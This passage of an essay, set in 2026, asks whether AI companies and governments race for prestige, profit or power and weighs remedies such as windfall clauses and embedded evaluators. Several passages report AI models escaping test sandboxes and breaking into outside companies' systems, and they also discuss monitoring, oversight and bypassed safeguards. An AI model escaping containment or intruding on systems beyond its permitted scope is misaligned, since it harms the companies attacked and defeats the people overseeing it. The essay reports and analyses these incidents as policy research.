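The second accusation came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. More than 1,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, including some who want AI development to slow down and some, such as Guillaume Verdon, who want it to speed up.

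The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the petition, said that Anthropic warned the public about self-improving AI but boasted of it to investors as a competitive advantage. The National reported his accusation in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the company did not immediately respond. Its share prospectus partly supports his claim. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

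Dario Amodei had already answered much of this before the listing, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had complained about, among other things, Anthropic's enormous deals for computing power and its dropped promise to pause. Amodei said that the policy changes had been necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law than the state passed. The Center for AI Safety claims that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Both could be right, since a company can support one clause and fight another.

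### Models that companies held back

Amodei's best evidence was Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had the first of them in February 2026 but did not release such models to the general public until June. In the meantime it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. Amodei wrote that selling the model to everyone would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead. He also cited filters against biological weapons, which block so much legitimate research that competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt Anthropic commercially, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

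If Amodei is right about the lead, Anthropic's decision to wait is strong evidence that a close rival doesn't always make a company careless, since Anthropic had a first to claim and a product to sell. Governments influenced some of the year's release dates but, by Amodei's account, not this initial decision.

OpenAI showed restraint mostly after something had gone wrong. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again.

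A worse incident happened the same month. During tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), OpenAI had left some safeguards off on purpose for the test. Anthropic's models also broke into the systems of three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used for the public versions.

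Such a test removes safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, so the containment has to be better than usual. The accidents resemble the Apollo 1 fire, which also happened in a test whose danger nobody had taken seriously enough. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the companies had often not gone through much safety testing and that this might have contributed to some of the incidents. Haste may explain part of it, but the organisational view explains it at least as well.

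On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that for two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it meant to release. It had also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that the resulting model would behave well. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. The company described the cost and delays as great. Monitoring alone now took computing power equal to about a fifth of what the monitored models used. OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

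Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether and that both were preparing to sell shares. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, thought more of its researchers would have left without the pause.

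A two-week pause is short compared with NASA's 20 months without a crewed flight after Apollo 1. But OpenAI paused even though nobody had died and its main competitor kept going, so a company can slow down alone, at least briefly. In late September it discovered another escape and paused training again. The second pause suggests that the repairs after July had not been enough, but also that the company was willing to accept the delay twice.

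Restraint can also bring prestige. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and analysts said the companies were using such warnings to seek public favour and to shape the rules before their share sales. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the pause in response. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that by late November Amodei was accusing rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. The desire for prestige may sometimes make companies more careful if they compete to look responsible and outsiders can tell real precautions from talk.

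### The money

The material rewards in AI are far larger than any Korolev or Barnard could have won. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. In a message on the day of the offering, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to bend "to either business or political pressure". It is too early to know whether he will keep that promise.

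AI companies will be under considerable financial pressure. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that the leading companies will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment and keep improving their models to justify their share prices.

Still, the extra money for coming first may be much smaller than the whole prize, since investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic similarly. But if the leader were worth $1.5 trillion and the runner-up 95% as much, the difference would be $75 billion. That much money could be reason enough to skip a test, and prestige might add little to the decision.

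The incentives look different for the individuals who decide. People who are already very rich may care less about another billion dollars than about who gets the credit. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which makes personal wealth a weaker explanation for their haste. But the Center for AI Safety points out that such gifts also buy influence, because people connected with Anthropic already fund most of the organisations that might criticise it.

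### Firsts that sell nothing

Prestige should be easier to see in achievements that bring in little revenue. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an experimental model that solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, after three former medallists had graded the answers. Google DeepMind announced its own two days later, after the contest's graders had checked its work. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. An OpenAI researcher replied that the organiser he spoke to had asked only for a delay until after the closing ceremony. OpenAI did not plan to release a model with such mathematical ability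 for months, so it had no product to sell yet. By the secrecy test, it hurried for publicity. It skipped official grading, though its answers turned out to be good.

Leaderboards offer a similar reward. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta took second place with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but the site's operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they expected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Meta gave the model away free, so it gained no sales from a better score, and its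 behaviour somewhat resembled that of the French students who paid to inflate their own marks.

The largest display of this kind came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check by hand. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and publishing quickly let mathematicians everywhere use the results, but it also left them much of the checking.

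A company can achieve a first without skipping the checks. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. thezvi's *AI #196* notes that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Few people would have believed the claim without that verification, so it was part of the achievement.

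All of these cases concern the checking of results. A mistaken proof wastes mathematicians' time but endangers nobody, so a company that hurries a proof might still be careful with a dangerous model. Such firsts also bring material rewards, because investors and gifted researchers want to back or join whoever seems to be ahead. After Llama 4 was poorly received, Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join it, so a reputation that attracts such people for less has financial value.

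### What founders and researchers have said about glory

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public some private documents, which are better evidence of motive than press releases. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop powerful AI. He thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email suggests that Altman wanted to beat a rival from the start, though he presented this as a matter of who could be trusted.

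Two years later, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should run it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute control of the technology. They asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and whether building artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation. In a private diary from the same year, Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B". The founders wrote about power, position and money in these papers, sometimes on the same page as sincere worry about safety.

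Some of the most direct statements suggest motives other than money. The investor Gavin Baker has said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, told colleagues many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. That is hearsay, and Page may have been talking about Google's survival. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described his own motive in a 2015 New Yorker article. He expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This is closer to Feoktistov's wish to ride in his own spacecraft than to a desire for fame, and like Feoktistov, Hinton understood the danger.

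Anthropic's leaders give a reason that is harder to classify. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described their belief that a company has to build advanced models itself to lead on safety. This is the "saviour premium" again, and it doesn't rule out coming a close second. Anthropic went further in 2026, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since agreed that this could have been handled better.

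Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, still gives talks to staff at the leading companies. He told Mills that they keep asking themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". People who ask that care how they will look, at least to themselves, so a company that wants to keep them has a reason to slow down as well as a reason to win.

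## Whether states race in AI for standing or for power

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan compared AI with the space race, which it said Americans had won, and called it "imperative" that they and their allies win this race too. The reasons it gave were about power. Whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect such statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to criticise them.

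In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to the Associated Press' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

### The case for staying ahead

Officials who want to race mostly talk about security. Vice-President JD Vance has warned that if Americans pause for safety, they could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make an AI pursue the goals people intend. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott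 Bessent argues that attackers are already using dangerous Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American companies to keep their lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to put extra work into alignment at the critical moment, and then let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

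In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes the world safer. Kreps thinks that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which nobody knows how powerful a rival's AI is, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but states racing for military power have good reasons to hide what they can do.

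Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader being willing to slow down. Matthew Rendall and two co-authors doubt, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the present US administration would slow down. They also point out that China might attack before the United States reached that point, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home.

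### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" itself. The Moon race ended with a landing, but a country that leads in military AI this year will still have to compete next year. They argue that a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to cripple its rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation.

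A lead is also hard to keep. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. An American company that hurries may therefore speed up its rivals.

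Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for making chips. These technologies depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than ideas.

The main reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon improve itself. If each system can design a better successor, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could close it. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but nobody knows whether they are right. Even a temporary lead may be worth more than they allow, since a spy agency could do a great deal in a few months if only its side had a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos.

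The lack of a finish line makes prestige harder to win too. In O'Neill's account, firsts bring prestige because success is clear-cut and public. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so one government could announce that it had won and its rival could deny it.

### What China seems to want

Rendall and colleagues hold that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders do not talk or act that way, at least in public, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Most accounts of a Chinese bid for superintelligence come from Americans, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from light regulation. Washington has been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions but tightening other limits on chips in November 2026.

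China's published plans focus largely on using AI. In August 2025 its cabinet told officials to spread AI through industry, science and public services under its "AI Plus" programme. That could be a good way to gain power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less.

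The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies. NDTV concludes that China is racing too, citing a count of 16 models that ten leading Chinese companies launched in September 2026, against ten to twelve from the main American ones. But the Chinese companies also compete with each other, so the count is weak evidence of what their government wants. Official silence is also weak evidence that a state isn't racing, since a state racing in secret would keep quiet too.

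China is a close rival in AI, whatever its government intends. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that Chinese models were six months behind, according to PolitiFact. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that a Chinese company would match the best new American model within six to 18 months.

### Signs of a desire for standing

Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison is odd, because Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, while R1 only caught up with an American model. Americans were shocked that a Chinese company could come so close, apparently for much less money. The shock was partly about rank, which fits Barnhart's expectation that states of similar rank compete for prestige. It was also about money, since Nvidia lost nearly $600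 billion of market value in a day.

China had an earlier shock of its own in May 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities kept Chinese media from showing the match live. Go has no military value, so they probably cared how a defeat would look, though they were also on bad terms with Google. Two months later the government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Officials had begun work on the plan before the match, so the defeat cannot have been the original reason for it.

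Governments also promote national champions, companies they favour to represent the country. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with the heads of China's largest private companies. The same month, President Emmanuel Macron urged the French to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Pride is one motive for such gestures, but governments also want jobs, tax revenue and less dependence on foreign suppliers.

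Under the secrecy test, China's habit of giving models away is evidence against a race for lasting power, because a state that expected a model to give it a decisive advantage would keep it secret. Publishing models can win a company admirers and customers, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that sharing models earned his company respect. The habit may be weakening, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

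The same test suggests that the American government wants more than prestige, since it would surely want an AI that could break into Chinese networks even if nobody ever heard of it. But Trump often talks about rank. The White House has publicised his declaration that America "started the AI race" and is going to win it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs but also 'create a lot of jobs'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he told a small-business event that America was leading China in AI, then immediately mentioned his coming visit to Xi. He may enjoy being ahead, or think it helps him negotiate.

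Prestige is probably part of the motive in both countries, but it is hard to show that prestige changes what they do. In the earlier worked example, prestige made no difference when the winner took the whole material prize. An official who believes that losing to China would mean subjugation has enough reason to hurry even without prestige.

### Whether governments have lowered safety

Soon after taking office in 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Quartz reports that he has since asked Congress to block AI rules made by individual states, promising that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America" if it does. Companies are freer to take risks as a result, though neither act is safety corner-cutting in the strict sense, because a government that openly repeals a rule does not break it.

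In spring 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed banks and officials, and the administration prepared an order on vetting the most powerful models. On 21 May Trump called it off hours before the signing ceremony, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Twelve days later he signed a similar order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The leaked text of the first order reportedly allowed 90 days. If so, worry about the race may have cut up to 60 days of testing, though 30 days was still more than the government had before.

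The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also measures danger only by hacking ability. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, uses a classified test of this ability to decide which models the framework covers. The framework would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but likely to resist human control.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted far more harshly, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 after 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* links the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards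 against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed.

Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

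An administration determined to beat China therefore interrupted the work of two leading American companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a close rival always makes a state careless. The interruption fits a concern for power better than a concern for standing, because a hacking tool in foreign hands threatens the government directly. Safety may not have been the only reason for the shutdown, since the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March.

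Outsiders can't tell how careful the government has been since then, because it has kept the framework secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in October. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that reviews before release are reasonable but calls for public thresholds, like those that export rules have long set for encryption. Without them, outsiders can't know whether officials are following their own rules.

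China has been adding rules on AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political content. In September 2026, the government added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework. In November, it announced plans for AI legislation, including safety standards for a system's whole life cycle.

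Chinese companies had rarely published safety reports. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found reports for only 3.6%. Tencent has since released an 81-page system card that includes independent tests, and DeepSeek has paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party has its own reason to care, because an AI that nobody controls could threaten its rule. But announcing a law is easy, and China has yet to show that it would hold back a leading model as the United States did in June.

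Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives their public positions. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump later said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition, which may be why they could agree on it.

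### Rivals who were not there

If China is not racing to superintelligence, the United States may be hurrying to beat a rival it does not have. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Americans have made this mistake at least twice.

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission. But in June 1942 German leaders decided against a full-scale bomb programme because it would take too long and use scarce materials and workers. The Americans did not know this and continued the Manhattan Project, their own bomb programme. In late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

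The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that December, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan was one reason to continue, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Richard Feynman, who decades later investigated the Challenger accident, said that he had joined the project because of Germany and had not thought to reconsider after its defeat.

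Some of the project's careless habits outlasted the war. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how a plutonium core approached a chain reaction, using only a screwdriver to keep two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation nine days later. He was not racing anyone, so the organisational view explains his death better than the other two.

The other mistake was the missile gap, the belief that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. *Are you really in a race?* draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the research organisation RAND. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles within about three years, and thousands later in the 1960s. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks and did not join the pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He wanted to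 prevent a nuclear attack, and there is no sign that he cared about glory. When he learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, he realised that Khrushchev had chosen not to build the missiles that the Air Force and the CIA had expected.

The Americans had hurried anyway. To save time, the Air Force built missile bases before it had finished testing the missiles, and fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas missile silos in 1963 and 1964. It had adopted this approach before the missile gap, so the false estimates only partly explain the hurry.

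The Soviet biological weapons programme was secret, so its leaders cannot have been seeking prestige abroad. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans were cheating and, partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machines without replacing it.

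An imaginary rival can cause as much haste as a real one because people act on what they believe. In the worked example, going fast raised a player's chance of winning from one-half to *w*. With no rival, the player would win at any speed and gain nothing by hurrying. If *p* is the probability that the player gives to having a rival at all, speed pays when

*p* × (*w* − ½) × *F* > *d* × *C*

With the earlier numbers and a possible loss of 30, a player who expects the winner to take everything should hurry if *p* is above 12%. If the runner-up gets 90% of the material prize and prestige is worth 5, *p* has to be above 80%. A large strategic prize can therefore make people hurry on thin evidence of a rival, while for a small prize with some prestige they need to be fairly sure the rival is there. This mistake is also less likely in contests for prestige, because a rival who wants applause has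 to perform in public. But the performance can be a bluff, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were.

A mistaken race can also become a real one. Arbel and Tokson warn that each country's spending looks like a threat to the other, which then spends more, and Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will push China into one. The missile gap followed this course. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the Soviets were not ahead, and the Soviets began a large build-up in the mid-1960s. By about 1970 they had more long-range missiles than the Americans.

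## What each view would have companies and governments do

Each view calls for a different remedy, and companies and governments have already tried a few of them.

### Sharing the money

If the material prize drives the race, companies could promise to give some of it away should they win. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed such a scheme years before O'Keefe wrote about glory. Under *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, while the promise still looked cheap.

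The scheme works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion. For a company with a 1% chance of making that much, the expected cost of signing is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

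O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality, but the clause would also modestly lower the financial part of the first-place premium. If the runner-up in the example earned nothing, the winner's advantage would fall by about 10%, from $5 trillion to about $4.5 trillion. If the runner-up earned 90% as much and had also signed, the advantage would fall by 20%, from $500 billion to $400 billion. It could never fall to zero, because the scheme's designers want companies always to gain from earning more and so have less reason to evade the promise.

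None of this reduces the prestige of coming first. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 30, rushing was the better choice whenever the first-place premium was above 12. When the runner-up got 90% of the material prize, the premium was 15, with 10 from money and 5 from prestige. Halving the money part would make safety the better choice. But if prestige alone were worth more than 12, the rivals would rush even if the winner gave away all the extra money. The donation might even add to the winner's prestige, since people admire philanthropists.

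O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall. They reply that a company can sign without waiting for a political majority, and that donations can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. But a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest by a rival.

### Sharing a first

If prestige drives the race, rivals could try to reach the goal together. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon in a speech to the United Nations, and asked why the first flight there should be a matter of national competition. Ten months earlier he had told NASA that only beating the Soviets justified the expense. Khrushchev was interested enough to discuss a joint flight with his son, but his government never formally accepted. Kennedy was killed in November, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without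 congressional consent.

The two countries did achieve a first together on 17 July 1975, when an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit. Ezell and Ezell (1978), in *The Partnership*, tell the story mostly from the American side, because Soviet officials politely refused to discuss history with them. In the foreword, Christopher Kraft, who ran NASA's Johnson Space Center, says the flight could hardly have happened sooner, because cooperation would have been very difficult while the spacecraft were little more than drawings. By the end of the 1960s, each side had a working craft to contribute.

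By then the race to the Moon was also over, so Apollo-Soyuz does not show that rivals can agree to reach a goal together while each still hopes to reach it first. It does show that rivals who cooperate could learn about each other's craft. People had died in earlier flights or tests of both, and Kraft writes that the engineers frankly discussed every part of the two programmes that the joint flight needed. Soviet engineers would have been very unlikely to do this in 1967. Even in the 1970s, some Americans accused NASA of giving away technology.

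During a race, the side that is ahead would have to give up an achievement it expects to reach first, and both sides would have to reveal secrets. Revealing secrets may be the bigger obstacle for AI companies, because a good training method is easier to copy than a spacecraft.

Elon Musk has suggested more modest cooperation, in which competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. A rival would have strong reason to search hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them and delay the launch.

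### Prestige for safety

People could also admire companies for something other than being first. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests in Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they are on time and do not crash. This kind of prestige is harder to win because a year without accidents attracts little notice, while a Moon landing is clear-cut and public. AI companies may also be able to hide near misses in a way that airlines cannot hide crashes.

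Dario Amodei thinks that AI companies already compete partly on safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Safety frameworks give him some support, since other leading companies published their own after Anthropic did in 2023. But a company that wants to set a good example also has another reason to race, because, as Amodei admits, a company has more of this influence when it leads. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

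The main objection is that outsiders can reward only what they see, so a company may gain prestige from a promise and then quietly weaken it. Anthropic did this with its promise to define each danger level in advance. According to Obsolete, the part it dropped was a set of detailed tests for warning signs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a larger gap in autumn 2026 when it studied Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that its public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Amodei called for a slowdown while the study was under way. Nobody outside the company could have compared his words with its conduct without access to that data.

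### Outsiders inside the companies

On the organisational view, companies and governments should let people report bad news without going through the hierarchy, which kept the warnings about Challenger and the R101 from the people in charge. As a partial remedy, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. California's 2025 AI safety law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

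An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company, can look for problems without waiting for an employee to report them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

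Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organisations can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

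The assessors have much less access to people. An AI safety researcher told NPR that none of them can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in depth. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

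Apollo's terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, also limit what it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

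This is a serious limit if the aim is to protect dissent. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had good reason to worry about the cold weather but could not prove the danger. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor who heard their argument would have needed Thiokol's confirmation, or separate evidence, before making it public.

Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside groups that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He later called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. Even if that is true, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

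Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. But governments appoint bank supervisors and give them powers over the banks, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators, whose main power is to publish. The evaluator METR takes no payment for its work, which helps, but it still depends on the companies for access.

Redactions can weaken the power to publish. METR's study of Anthropic's progress was separate from the embedded arrangement. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR noted that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially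 sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since information can make a race more dangerous. But hiding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

### Slowing everyone at once

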